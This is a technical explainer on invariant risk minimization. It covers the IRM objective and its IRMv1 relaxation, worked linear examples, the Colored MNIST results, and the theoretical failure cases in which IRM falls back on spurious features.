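# Invariant Risk Minimization and Its Difficulties with Heterogeneous Environments and Spatiotemporal Data

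## What problem is invariant risk minimization meant to solve?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a way of training machine-learning models on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, cities or years, so that the model relies only on patterns that hold in every source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* because models often predict well on data like their training data but badly once circumstances change. They reasoned that a pattern that holds across all the training sources is more likely to hold in the next one.

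IRM has a mixed record. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of its inventors, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* that there was limited evidence that it improved on ordinary training. Part of the trouble is that the data sources have to differ in the right respects, and when sensors record continuously over space and time, it may be unclear where one source ends and the next begins.

### Ordinary training and the cow on the beach

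Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). One collects n examples, each an input x with its label y, and picks a loss function ℓ that measures how far a prediction f(x) lies from y. Training then searches for the f with the lowest average loss:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimization pools the data from all sources and minimizes the average loss over the n examples. As n grows, this average approaches the expected loss on new data, provided the new data follow the same distribution as the pool. The average doesn't depend on why an input predicts a label, so training favors any correlation that lowers it.

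Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the danger with a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on pasture, and 90% in another's. In an equal mixture of the two, the figure is 85%, so a model can reduce its loss considerably by checking whether the picture is green. Even if the model also uses the animal's shape, using the background lowers the loss further as long as it adds information that the model has not already extracted from the shape. The model then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. Driving the training error to zero does not prevent this because, on Lopez-Paz's hypothesis, a network first learns the simple colour rule and then memorises the few training pictures that contradict it.

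The example is based on a real observation. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran pictures of cows through Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. Its top label for a cow on an alpine pasture was "cow", at 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow by the sea included "beach" and "water" and no animal.

They then measured the problem on photographs from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. They trained a network on images from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of test images from those ten locations and 41.04% of images from nine others in the same region, with a similar mix of species. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery, reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. Scenery therefore explains some of the mistakes, but the error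 rate still more than doubled at new locations, presumably in part because of differences in lighting, camera type and viewing angle.

### Environments, and what varies between them

Pooling data discards the record of where each example came from, and machine-learning practitioners often do this on purpose. The US standards agency NIST collected handwritten digits from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular version of that dataset, shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling also erases the evidence of which patterns change from writer to writer, which Arjovsky and colleagues want to keep.

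In invariant risk minimization, an environment is a set of data from one joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs and labels, such as the data from one hospital, city or period. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in all the environments under consideration. It is spurious if it predicts the label in some environments through a relation that changes in others. Green pasture is spurious in this sense because its link with cows, though real in both countries' pictures, changes from 80% to 90% between them.

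The aim is out-of-distribution generalization, meaning good prediction on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues set a demanding standard for it. Writing Rᵉ(f) for the expected loss of f in environment e, they want a low value of

R^OOD(f) = max Rᵉ(f), over all e in E_all

where E_all contains the training environments and every other environment that could arise from the same system. A predictor with a fine average and one disastrous environment fails this test.

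No predictor works under every conceivable change, so one has to specify which changes count. The field does this with structural causal models. Such a model has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes (its "parents") and an independent noise term, and it contains no causal loops. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. Each intervention produces a new joint distribution, and hence a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues allow every intervention that preserves the expected value of the label given its parents and keeps the variance of the label's noise within a finite range.

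### A two-input example

A small example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows the whole difficulty with three equations. In Lopez-Paz's notation, where the number e sets the scale of the noise in each environment, they read:

- X₁ ← Gaussian(0, e²)
- Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, e²)
- X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

The second number in each bracket is a variance. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂ with a linear formula that minimises squared error.

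With X₁ alone, the best slope is 1 whatever the value of e, because Y is X₁ plus noise that has nothing to do with X₁. Adding X₂ helps, since X₂ carries information about that noise. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals the noise in Y (variance e²) plus the noise in X₂ (variance 1), and the best linear guess at the noise in Y is the fraction e²/(e²+1) of that difference. The best prediction is therefore X₁ + [e²/(e²+1)]·(X₂ − X₁), which gives

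weight on X₁ = 1/(e²+1), weight on X₂ = e²/(e²+1)

These weights depend on the environment. Working them out for e² = 1 and e² = 10, together with the mean squared error of each regression, gives:

| Inputs | Weights at e² = 1 | Error | Weights at e² = 10 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| X₂ alone | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.91 |

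The regression on X₁ alone is the only one with a stable slope, but it is also the least accurate in both environments. ERM minimizes average error, so it does not select this regression. On an equal mixture of the two environments, ERM gives weights of about 0.15 to X₁ and 0.85 to X₂, with an average error of 0.85, compared with 5.5 for X₁ alone.

In a new environment with e² = 0.1, the pooled predictor's error is about 0.72, while X₁ alone would give 0.1. If e² stays at 1 but the variance of the noise in X₂ grows to 100, as it might if X₂ came from a failing instrument, the pooled predictor's error rises to about 72, while that of X₁ alone stays at 1. Since E_all allows any change to the equation for X₂, including setting X₂ to a million, only a predictor that puts no weight on X₂ has a finite worst-case error.

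Minimising the worst error over the training environments, instead of the average, makes matters worse in this example. The error of every linear predictor is at least as high at e² = 10 as at e² = 1, so the procedure returns the best weights for e² = 10, with 0.91 on X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under standard regularity conditions, worst-case training amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments. Looking for features with the same distribution everywhere, a common strategy in domain adaptation (the transfer of a model from one data source to another), does not help either, because the distribution of X₁ itself changes with e.

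### Covariate shift and concept shift

The literature on changing data distinguishes covariate shift, in which the input distribution P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not, from concept shift, in which P(Y|X) changes. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that much of the existing work deals only with covariate shift.

Whether a shift is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on which features are considered. A photograph of a cow on a beach shows a cow in every country, so the cow problem is a covariate shift if the features are all the pixels, with beach cows just rare in the training data. If the only feature is background colour, it is a concept shift, because green predicts a cow more reliably in one country than in the other. The same is true of the two-input example. With X₁ as the only input, moving from e² = 1 to e² = 10 spreads out the inputs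 and scatters Y more widely around the best prediction, but doesn't change that prediction. With both inputs, the same move changes the best weights.

IRM depends on the weight on X₂ changing between training environments. If it were the same in all of them, nothing in the data would show that X₂ is spurious. IRM also needs the equation for Y to stay the same. If its slope on X₁ were 1 in one city and 2 in another, X₁ would have no stable relation to the label either, and an invariance method would have nothing useful to find.

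How common each kind of shift is depends on the field. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), shifts in the inputs are more common in computer vision, where human labels are consistent across images, while changes in P(Y|X) are more common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders (unrecorded causes that affect both inputs and label). Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar suggestion in their paper's closing dialogue. They think ERM has a good chance of working when people produce the labels by looking at the inputs, given enough data and coverage. They expect more from invariance when the label comes from another source, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

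Covariate shift and concept shift cannot always be told apart. If one hospital treats only children and another only the elderly, their data cannot show whether the relation between symptoms and disease differs between the hospitals for patients of the same age. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that the usual definition of concept shift is ill-defined where the inputs of two environments do not overlap.

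### Invariant causal prediction

IRM descends from a statistical method with a different purpose, which was to find out which of a list of measured variables directly cause a target Y. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) assume that some subset S* of the variables determines Y through the same function in every environment, with noise that has the same distribution in each and is independent of the variables in S*. In a structural causal model without hidden causes of Y, the direct causes of Y form such a subset, so long as no intervention changes the equation for Y.

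For every subset S of the variables, the procedure tests whether a single regression of Y on S fits all environments, with residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values) that follow the same distribution in each. A quick version fits one linear regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have equal mean and variance across environments. Several subsets usually pass, and the method reports only the variables that appear in all of them. If each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then S* passes with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, the reported variables all belong to S*.

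That guarantee is strong, but it makes the method cautious. With only one environment, the empty subset passes, so the method selects no causes. With unlimited data, adding environments never shrinks the set of causes the method can identify, and may enlarge it. In simulations by Peters and colleagues over 100 settings, the method kept the rate of false selections at or below the 5% target, while each rival procedure reached 40% or more in some setting. However, the method was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 settings.

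They also give a rule for splitting a dataset into environments. The guarantee still holds if the split uses a variable that Y does not influence, such as one that precedes Y in time. Splitting by a variable that Y does influence can destroy the invariance.

Three features of the method made it hard to use for tasks like image recognition. First, it needs variables that are already meaningful, and no individual pixel is a cause of the label "cow". Second, the number of subsets doubles with every added variable. On yeast data with 6,170 genes, Peters and colleagues had to narrow the candidates to ten per target gene and then tried only subsets of up to three. Third, it requires the noise to have the same distribution in every environment. In the two-input example, the subset {X₁} has the right slope in both environments, but its residual variance is 1 in one and 10 in the other, so with enough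 data the test rejects it. The test also rejects the other subsets, so the method returns nothing.

Arjovsky and colleagues set out to remove these obstacles. Peters and colleagues had sketched a nonlinear version of their test, but it still chose among given variables. IRM instead trains a representation Φ, the features that a model computes from its raw input, and a predictor w that uses those features. It requires the same w to be optimal in every training environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that the average label for a given value of Φ(X) must be the same in every environment where that value occurs. The spread around the average may differ, so X₁ now meets the requirement. A representation that discards all of the input also meets it, since the average of Y is zero in every environment of the example, so the objective has to reward accuracy as well as invariance.

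## What does the IRM objective ask for, and how is it computed?

To reward accuracy and invariance together, Arjovsky and colleagues make accuracy the goal and invariance a constraint. Over all representations Φ and predictors w, they

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ), for every e in E_tr

E_tr is the set of training environments, and w∘Φ is the complete model, which applies w to Φ(x). The argmin is the set of predictors with the lowest expected loss in environment e, so the second line requires a single w to be optimal in every training environment. Among the pairs (Φ, w) that meet this requirement, IRM picks the one with the lowest summed loss. With only one training environment, the model with the lowest loss already satisfies the constraint, so IRM reduces to ERM.

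### What the constraint means for a classifier

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Take all the examples in environment e for which Φ(X) has some value h. Suppose that a fraction p of them have label 1, and that w gives this label probability q. The expected loss at h is

−p·log q − (1−p)·log(1−q)

which is lowest at q = p. If w may be any function at all, it can take a separate value at each h, so the best w in environment e outputs the true probability Pᵉ(Y = 1 | Φ(X) = h) everywhere. A single w can be best in all environments only if these probabilities agree wherever the same h occurs in more than one of them. The argument is the same for more than two classes. Lopez-Paz writes the result as a statement of conditional independence:

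Y ⊥ E | Φ(X)

where E is the environment that an example comes from. To someone who already knows Φ(X), the name of the hospital or city gives no further information about the label. This is stricter in general than the earlier condition on average labels, but for labels of 0 and 1 the two coincide, since the average is then the probability of a 1.

### Why the problem is hard to solve directly

The constraint contains a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Checking one candidate Φ requires training a new w to optimality in every environment. Each gradient descent step on Φ also requires knowing how each optimal w would change if Φ changed slightly, and training a neural network takes many of these steps.

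Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, add that the inner problems can share a solution only if each has several, which makes two-level problems even harder. That requirement is too strong as a general rule, because with Φ(X) = X₁ in the two-input example, every environment has the same single best linear w, which is 1. In a large neural network, however, the inner problems usually do have many solutions.

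### From the constraint to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They minimise

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e) ]

where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and the number λ ≥ 0 sets how much that counts.

The obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the best predictor for environment e. For linear w and squared loss, a formula gives that best predictor: E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[ΦY]. The two-input example shows why this choice fails. Let the representation be (x₁, c·x₂), where c sets how much of the spurious input it carries, and let w = (1, 0), so that the model uses only X₁. The best weights in environment e are 1/(e²+1) and e²/((e²+1)c), and the squared distance works out as

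[e²/(e²+1)]²·(1 + 1/c²)

At e² = 1 this is 0.5 for c = 1 and about 25 for c = 0.1. At c = 0 it suddenly drops to zero, because X₂ is no longer in the representation and w is optimal. A search by small steps would miss this isolated zero, because the slope would move it towards larger values of c.

The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. The best weights solve the equation E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], and one can measure how badly w violates that equation without solving it:

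D = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖²

In the example this equals c²e⁴, a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0.

Training could still shrink the penalty D toward zero without making the model any more invariant. Multiplying Φ by 0.01 and w by 100, for example, leaves the model's predictions unchanged but reduces D by a factor of 10,000. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w in advance and training only Φ. This loses nothing in principle, because Φ can absorb any invertible change to w.

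They then show that w can be a single number. Let v be the vector of weights that a linear model puts on its inputs. If the risks are convex and differentiable, one can split v into a Φ and a w that is optimal in every environment exactly when

vᵀ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 for every e

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when all the weights in v grow by the same factor. To test a linear model, it is therefore enough to check whether multiplying its output by a number other than 1 would lower the risk in any environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves that for nonlinear Φ with squared or logistic loss, too, a scalar w admits the same models as a linear w of any dimension. Both choices of w admit every model that is invariant when w is unrestricted, but they can also admit others.

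The gradient of the risk with respect to w extends the penalty from squared loss to other losses. This gives the practical version, IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·‖∇_{w|w=1} Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ]

Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy multiplier that stays at 1. As Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, squared loss and cross-entropy are convex in w, so a derivative of zero means 1 is the best multiplier for that environment. A positive derivative means the outputs are too large, and a negative one means they are too small. Squaring the derivatives keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling across environments. For squared loss, the derivative equals 2·E[Φ²]·(1 − w*), where w* is the environment's best multiplier, so the penalty depends on the size of the predictions as well as on how far w* is from 1.

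The risk is convex in w, but the penalty is not convex in Φ. Even for linear models, the solutions with zero penalty form several separate pieces, one of which contains the model that always predicts zero. The solution that training reaches can therefore depend on the initialization.

### The penalty on the two-input example

For squared loss and a prediction f, the derivative in environment e is gᵉ = 2·E[f·(f − Y)]. If f = a·X₁ + b·X₂, the three equations of the example give

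gᵉ = 2·[e²·(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b²]

Take two training environments with e² = 1 and e² = 4. Four predictors compare as follows:

| Predictor | gᵉ at e² = 1 | gᵉ at e² = 4 | Summed penalty (λ = 1) | Summed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8·X₂ | 0.64 | −1.28 | 2.05 | 1.68 |
| 0.29·X₁ + 0.71·X₂ (ERM) | 0.61 | −0.61 | 0.75 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The best slope on X₂ alone is 0.67 at e² = 1 and 0.89 at e² = 4. A slope of 0.8 is too steep for the first environment and too shallow for the second, so the derivatives have opposite signs. The ERM solution has the same defect. It balances the two environments, so its derivatives sum to zero, but neither derivative is zero.

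We can find every predictor with zero penalty by writing gᵉ/2 as e²·A + b², where A is the expression in round brackets. If this is zero for two different values of e², then A and b² must both be zero, so b = 0 and a² − a = 0, which means a is 0 or 1. Two environments therefore rule out every linear predictor except X₁ and the constant zero. Only the risk term distinguishes these two, and it is 5 for X₁ and 10 for zero. One environment would not be enough, because at e² = 1, for example, the pairs (a, b) with zero penalty form an ellipse that includes (0.5, 0.5), the weights ERM would choose there.

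### Choosing the penalty weight

At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM, and as λ grows without limit it approaches the hard constraint, though slowly in the example. Minimising the full objective for e² = 1 and e² = 4 gives X₂ a weight of 0.71 at λ = 0, 0.20 at λ = 100, 0.10 at λ = 1,000 and 0.05 at λ = 10,000. Near the invariant solution, the risk falls in proportion to the weight on X₂, while the penalty rises with the fourth power of that weight, so a tenfold increase in λ only slightly more than halves the weight.

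Practitioners use very large values of λ. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a short demonstration program that multiplies the risk by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to setting λ = 100,000. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports a search over values from 10 to 100,000. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose among such values.

Using a large λ from the first step can be harmful, because the zero predictor also has no penalty. For predictors of the form a·X₁, the penalty in environment e is 4e⁴a²(1−a)², which is zero at a = 0 and a = 1 and peaks between them at a = 0.5. A model that starts with small outputs has a below 0.5, so a strong penalty pushes it towards zero. It helps to train with a weak penalty until the model predicts reasonably well, and then raise λ.

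The original code for the Colored MNIST experiment, described below, follows such a schedule, with a sudden jump in λ at a set step. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) reports that, of the jump times tested, only those at about step 200 to 300 worked on Colored MNIST, and none worked well on an extended version of the task. With batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, results on Colored MNIST were fairly consistent even without a jump. The optimiser also affects the results. Adam, a common training algorithm, adapts its steps to a running record of past gradients, and *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that clearing this record at the end of the first phase can improve IRMv1. This sensitivity to the schedule makes the method hard to use on a new problem, where the right time for the jump is unknown.

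### Estimating the penalty from samples

The penalty is the square of an expected value, so squaring a noisy estimate of that value introduces a bias. If ĝ is the average derivative over n examples, the expected value of ĝ² is the true g² plus the variance of ĝ. For f = X₁ in the two-input example, the true penalty is zero, but ĝ² has an expected value of 4e⁴/n. With e² = 4 and 100 examples, that is 0.64. Multiplying by λ = 1,000 gives 640, compared with a risk of 4 for that environment. The noise would therefore penalise the correct predictor heavily and encourage smaller outputs during training.

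Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by computing the derivative on two independent batches from the same environment and multiplying the results. Since the errors are independent, the expected value of the product is exactly g². Their program gets the two batches by splitting one shuffled batch into its odd-numbered and even-numbered examples. A single product can be negative, unlike a true squared gradient, but the errors average out over many steps.

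The original implementation for Colored MNIST used all 50,000 training images at every step. Zhang and colleagues later found that small batches raised IRMv1's average accuracy across several test environments from 67.13% to 68.33%. They attribute the gain to the randomness of small batches, which helps training escape poor local solutions.

### The linear guarantee

A model that is invariant across the training environments is useful only if it remains so elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does for a class of linear problems. The label follows

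Y = Z₁·γ + ε

where Z₁ is a set of hidden variables, the weights γ are the same in every environment, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. The model receives X = S(Z₁, Z₂), a fixed linear mixture of Z₁ with other variables Z₂. These may correlate with Z₁ and with the noise in any way, so they are a source of spurious features. It must be possible to recover Z₁ from X by a linear formula.

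Let d be the number of inputs and r the rank of the matrix Φ, which is the number of independent features that it keeps. The training environments lie in "linear general position of degree r" if

|E_tr| > d − r + d/r

and, for every non-zero vector x,

dim span{ E[XᵉXᵉᵀ]x − E[Xᵉεᵉ] : e in E_tr } > d − r

By the theorem, if the environments meet both conditions and a Φ of rank r gives an invariant predictor across the training environments, then Φ also gives an invariant predictor across all environments in E_all.

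In the second condition, the vector inside the braces is half the gradient of the squared error in environment e, for a predictor whose weights differ from the ideal ones by x. For w to be optimal on Φ in that environment, Φ must map this gradient to zero. A matrix of rank r maps only a (d − r)-dimensional space to zero. If the gradients from the various environments span more dimensions than that, Φ cannot map them all to zero, and the wrong predictor violates the constraint in at least one environment. The condition therefore requires the environments to differ enough that no wrong predictor satisfies the constraint in all of them.

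The result requires many environments. With 100 inputs, it requires more than 199 for a representation that keeps one feature, more than 100 for one that keeps ten, and more than 52 for one that keeps fifty. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic and report that two environments are often enough in practice.

They also prove that, given enough environments, the second condition fails only for a set of covariance matrices of measure zero, so randomly chosen matrices would almost surely satisfy it. But real environments share structure, so this result gives limited assurance that they satisfy the condition. In the two-input example, the desired representation keeps one of two inputs, so the first condition requires four environments. No number of environments satisfies the second condition, because the environments differ only in e², and all the gradients point in the same direction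 for x = (x₁, 0). Two environments still single out X₁ and zero, as shown above. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, and IRM may or may not work when they fail.

In a simulation with two groups of ten inputs and only three environments, Arjovsky and colleagues found that IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight variants, including some with hidden common causes that the theorem does not allow. They could not prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear models.

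The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Ahuja and colleagues supply a version for finite samples, under a stricter form of the diversity condition and with a finite set H of candidate linear models. If the number of examples exceeds

(16L⁴/τ²)·log(2|H|/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ every solution lies within √τ of the ideal weights. Here L is an upper bound on the derivative of the loss for any one example, and τ sets how much penalty a solution may retain. By this bound, halving the distance takes 16 times as much data.

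### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is an artificial image task from the 2019 paper. Arjovsky and colleagues took the handwritten digits of MNIST and assigned label 0 to the digits 0–4 and label 1 to 5–9. They then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a model that identifies every digit correctly still predicts only 75% of the labels correctly. Finally, they coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label (red for 1, green for 0) in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

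In training, colour is the better guide, right in 85% of cases on average, but its reliability varies between environments, while that of the digit stays at 75%. A classifier that relies on colour will be overconfident in the first environment or underconfident in the second, and the derivative with respect to w detects exactly this kind of error. Over ten runs with small neural networks, the mean accuracies were:

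| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

ERM relies on colour, so it does far worse than guessing once the colours are reversed. Its training accuracy exceeds the 85% that colour alone allows, presumably because the network memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM's accuracy is about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test. It comes within about six points of the greyscale model, which receives no colour information, although IRM has to learn from the data that colour is the unstable feature. Its invariance is imperfect, especially for the most extreme outputs, where there are few examples for estimating the difference between environments.

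Kamath and colleagues reduce the task to two bits, one for the digit group and one for the colour, with labels of +1 and −1, and solve it exactly for squared loss. ERM predicts 0.89 when both bits indicate +1, but −0.31 when the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1, so its prediction always has the sign indicated by the colour. IRM predicts 0.5 or −0.5 according to the digit alone. The simplified version with a scalar w has the same solution for this task.

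The comparison in the table was nevertheless uneven. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original experimenters set the training options for ERM arbitrarily, but for IRM they tried random settings and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments. A real user couldn't choose settings this way because they would have no test environment. When Kamath and colleagues reran the task with squared loss and random settings for both methods, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the IRMv1 model with the best training objective value, the one a user would have picked, did notably worse on the test data than a model that always predicts zero.

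## When does IRM pick the wrong features although stable ones exist?

IRM can fail for reasons other than poor tuning. It can settle on spurious features even when the input contains invariant features that predict the label well, the environment of every example is known, and data are unlimited. This happens because spurious features sometimes satisfy IRM's constraint, or violate it too slightly to matter. Most of this section assumes unlimited data to exclude the effects of sampling noise.

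### Too few environments for the spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a simple classification problem. The label y is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise, and it generates two groups of hidden variables:

- z_c ~ Gaussian(y·μ_c, σ_c²), the d_c invariant features
- z_e ~ Gaussian(y·μ_e, σ_e²), the d_e spurious features

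The mean μ_c and variance σ_c² are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e² vary. The model receives x = f(z_c, z_e), where f mixes the variables without losing information. IRM should find the best predictor that uses only z_c, which the paper calls the optimal invariant predictor. This predictor weights z_c by 2μ_c/σ_c² in every environment.

Suppose f is linear and there are E training environments. If E > d_e, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero predictor ignores z_e, except in some degenerate cases. If E ≤ d_e and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some representation that uses z_e satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor, so IRM's solution relies on spurious features.

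IRM can use spurious features when their combination is stable across the training environments. Suppose the two labels are equally common, all variances are 1, and one invariant feature has mean y. Two spurious features have means 1.5y and 0.5y in one environment, and 0.5y and 1.5y in the other. Each is unstable on its own, but their sum has mean 2y and variance 2 in both environments, so the best weight on the sum is the same in both. A classifier is right 84% of the time if it uses only the invariant feature, 92% if it uses only the sum, and 96% if it uses both. IRM chooses the classifier that uses both. Linear ERM does too if the two environments contribute equally, so the IRM constraint makes no difference here. In a new environment with spurious means of −1.5y and −0.5y, this classifier's accuracy drops to 28%.

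In a third environment with means y and 0.5y, the sum would have mean 1.5y and would no longer look invariant. In general, each environment adds one equation that the weights on the spurious features must satisfy, and d_e weights can usually satisfy d_e equations.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when E ≤ d_e, a predictor that uses no invariant features can satisfy IRM's constraint and make fewer training errors than the optimal invariant predictor, as the sum does above (92% accuracy against 84%). This requires the stable combination of spurious features to be a stronger signal than the invariant features, which is more likely when d_e is much larger than E.

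A simulation with three invariant and six spurious features tested the threshold. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones 99.8%, until the spurious means were reversed at test time. Under this reversal, IRM did about as badly as ERM with up to five environments and usually with six, but far better with seven. Even then, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless λ and the learning rate were tuned carefully.

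This threshold depends only on the number of spurious features, not on the size of the raw input as in the original IRM theorem. The result also covers what happens with fewer environments. Colored MNIST has one spurious feature, colour, which may be why two training environments were enough. Photographs taken in the wild have many more spurious features. The exact threshold depends on the linear mixture, the Gaussian features and the linear independence of the means, but the underlying problem of having more adjustable weights than equations can arise in other models too.

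### A nonlinear model that only looks invariant

If the representation may be nonlinear, counting environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that nearly satisfies the IRMv1 penalty and still behaves like ERM on a shifted test distribution. In the simplified version, with σ_e² = 1, it works as follows:

1. Draw a ball of radius √(ε·d_e), for some ε > 1, around each point where the spurious features have their mean for one label in one training environment.
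2. If z_e falls inside a ball, output z_c and replace z_e with zeros.
3. If z_e falls outside every ball, output both z_c and z_e.
4. On top, use one fixed linear predictor, with the optimal invariant weights on z_c and the ERM weights on z_e.

The construction exploits a property of high-dimensional Gaussians. With d_e features of variance 1, almost every sample lies at a distance of about √d_e from its mean, so a slightly larger ball catches nearly all of them. The fraction of training examples outside the balls is at most

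p = exp(−d_e·min(ε−1, (ε−1)²)/8)

For d_e = 100 and ε = 2, fewer than four in a million training examples fall outside the balls. On all the others, the model is identical to the optimal invariant predictor. Only the examples outside the balls contribute to the gradient in the penalty, so the penalty shrinks in proportion to p², apart from a factor that grows with d_e and the size of the means. On those examples the model follows ERM, which tends to lower the risk, so it may even achieve a lower IRMv1 objective than the truly invariant predictor. Telling the two predictors apart would require a number of examples exponential in d_e.

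If a test environment's spurious mean lies at least (√ε + δ)·√d_e from the centre of every ball, almost all its examples fall outside the balls, where the model is the same as the ERM classifier. With five training environments, d_e = 100, ε = 2 and δ = 3, the balls have a radius of 14, the new mean is at least 44 from every centre, and at most about 0.02% of test examples fall inside any of the balls. If the new environment also reverses the spurious correlations strongly enough, and the ERM weights worked reasonably well in each training environment, the error rate exceeds 97.5% minus that share.

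For the theorem to hold, f only has to preserve information, and the proof would also work for other distributions that concentrate around their means. The proof relies on the representation being free to behave one way where there are training data and another way where there are none. The theorem shows that such a model exists and that the objective barely penalises it, but not that gradient descent would find it.

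Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can memorise the training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that ERM would do just as well if the training environments covered the whole range of possible ones. Colored MNIST falls between these two cases. Both colours occur with every digit during training, so there is no region without training data where a model could switch to ERM. But the training environments don't include the reversed proportions of the test environment, and ERM fails there. The theorem is therefore a serious warning about test data that look unlike any training data, but a weaker one about familiar inputs in new proportions.

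### Rescaling is a weak test

IRMv1 tests whether rescaling a predictor's output would lower its risk in any training environment. A predictor can pass this test without being invariant, as Kamath and colleagues show with their two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The digit bit is wrong in 10% of cases in every environment. The colour bit is wrong in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other, so the digit is the better guide in both. In the test environment, the colour bit is wrong in 90% of cases.

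The table gives each predictor's output when the digit bit is +1 (for −1, the signs reverse) and its loss, which is half the squared error. "Scalar IRM" imposes the constraint exactly but restricts w to a single number.

| Predictor | Output if colour agrees | Output if colour disagrees | Loss at 20% | Loss at 25% | Loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
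| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Scalar IRM depends on colour more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. Raising λ makes the IRMv1 solution worse here because it moves it from the ERM row towards the scalar IRM row.

To find out why, write a and b for the outputs when the bits agree and disagree, and β for the share of wrong colour bits. Rescaling cannot lower the risk if

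[0.9a² + 0.1b² − 0.9a + 0.1b] + β·(b − a)·[0.8(a + b) − 1] = 0

For this to hold at two values of β, the first bracket and the factor that multiplies β must both be zero. Then either a = b, which gives a = b = 0.8 or the zero predictor (a = b = 0), or a + b = 1.25, which gives 0.96 and 0.29 in either order. These solutions satisfy the equation for every β, so adding environments, even infinitely many, eliminates none of them. Of these solutions, the pair with a = 0.96 has the lowest training loss as long as the average β is below about 0.29.

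Full IRM rejects this pair because it lets w assign a separate value to each output. An output of 0.96 would have to equal the average label of the examples that receive it, but that average is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other.

The extra solutions exist only if the digit bit is wrong in less than 14.6% of cases (or more than 85.4%), so the original Colored MNIST, where it is wrong in 25%, does not have them. All the predictors in the table also choose the label indicated by the digit when the bits disagree, so they classify equally well and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these error rates, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM. The failure was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour separately. They also found a similar example for logistic loss.

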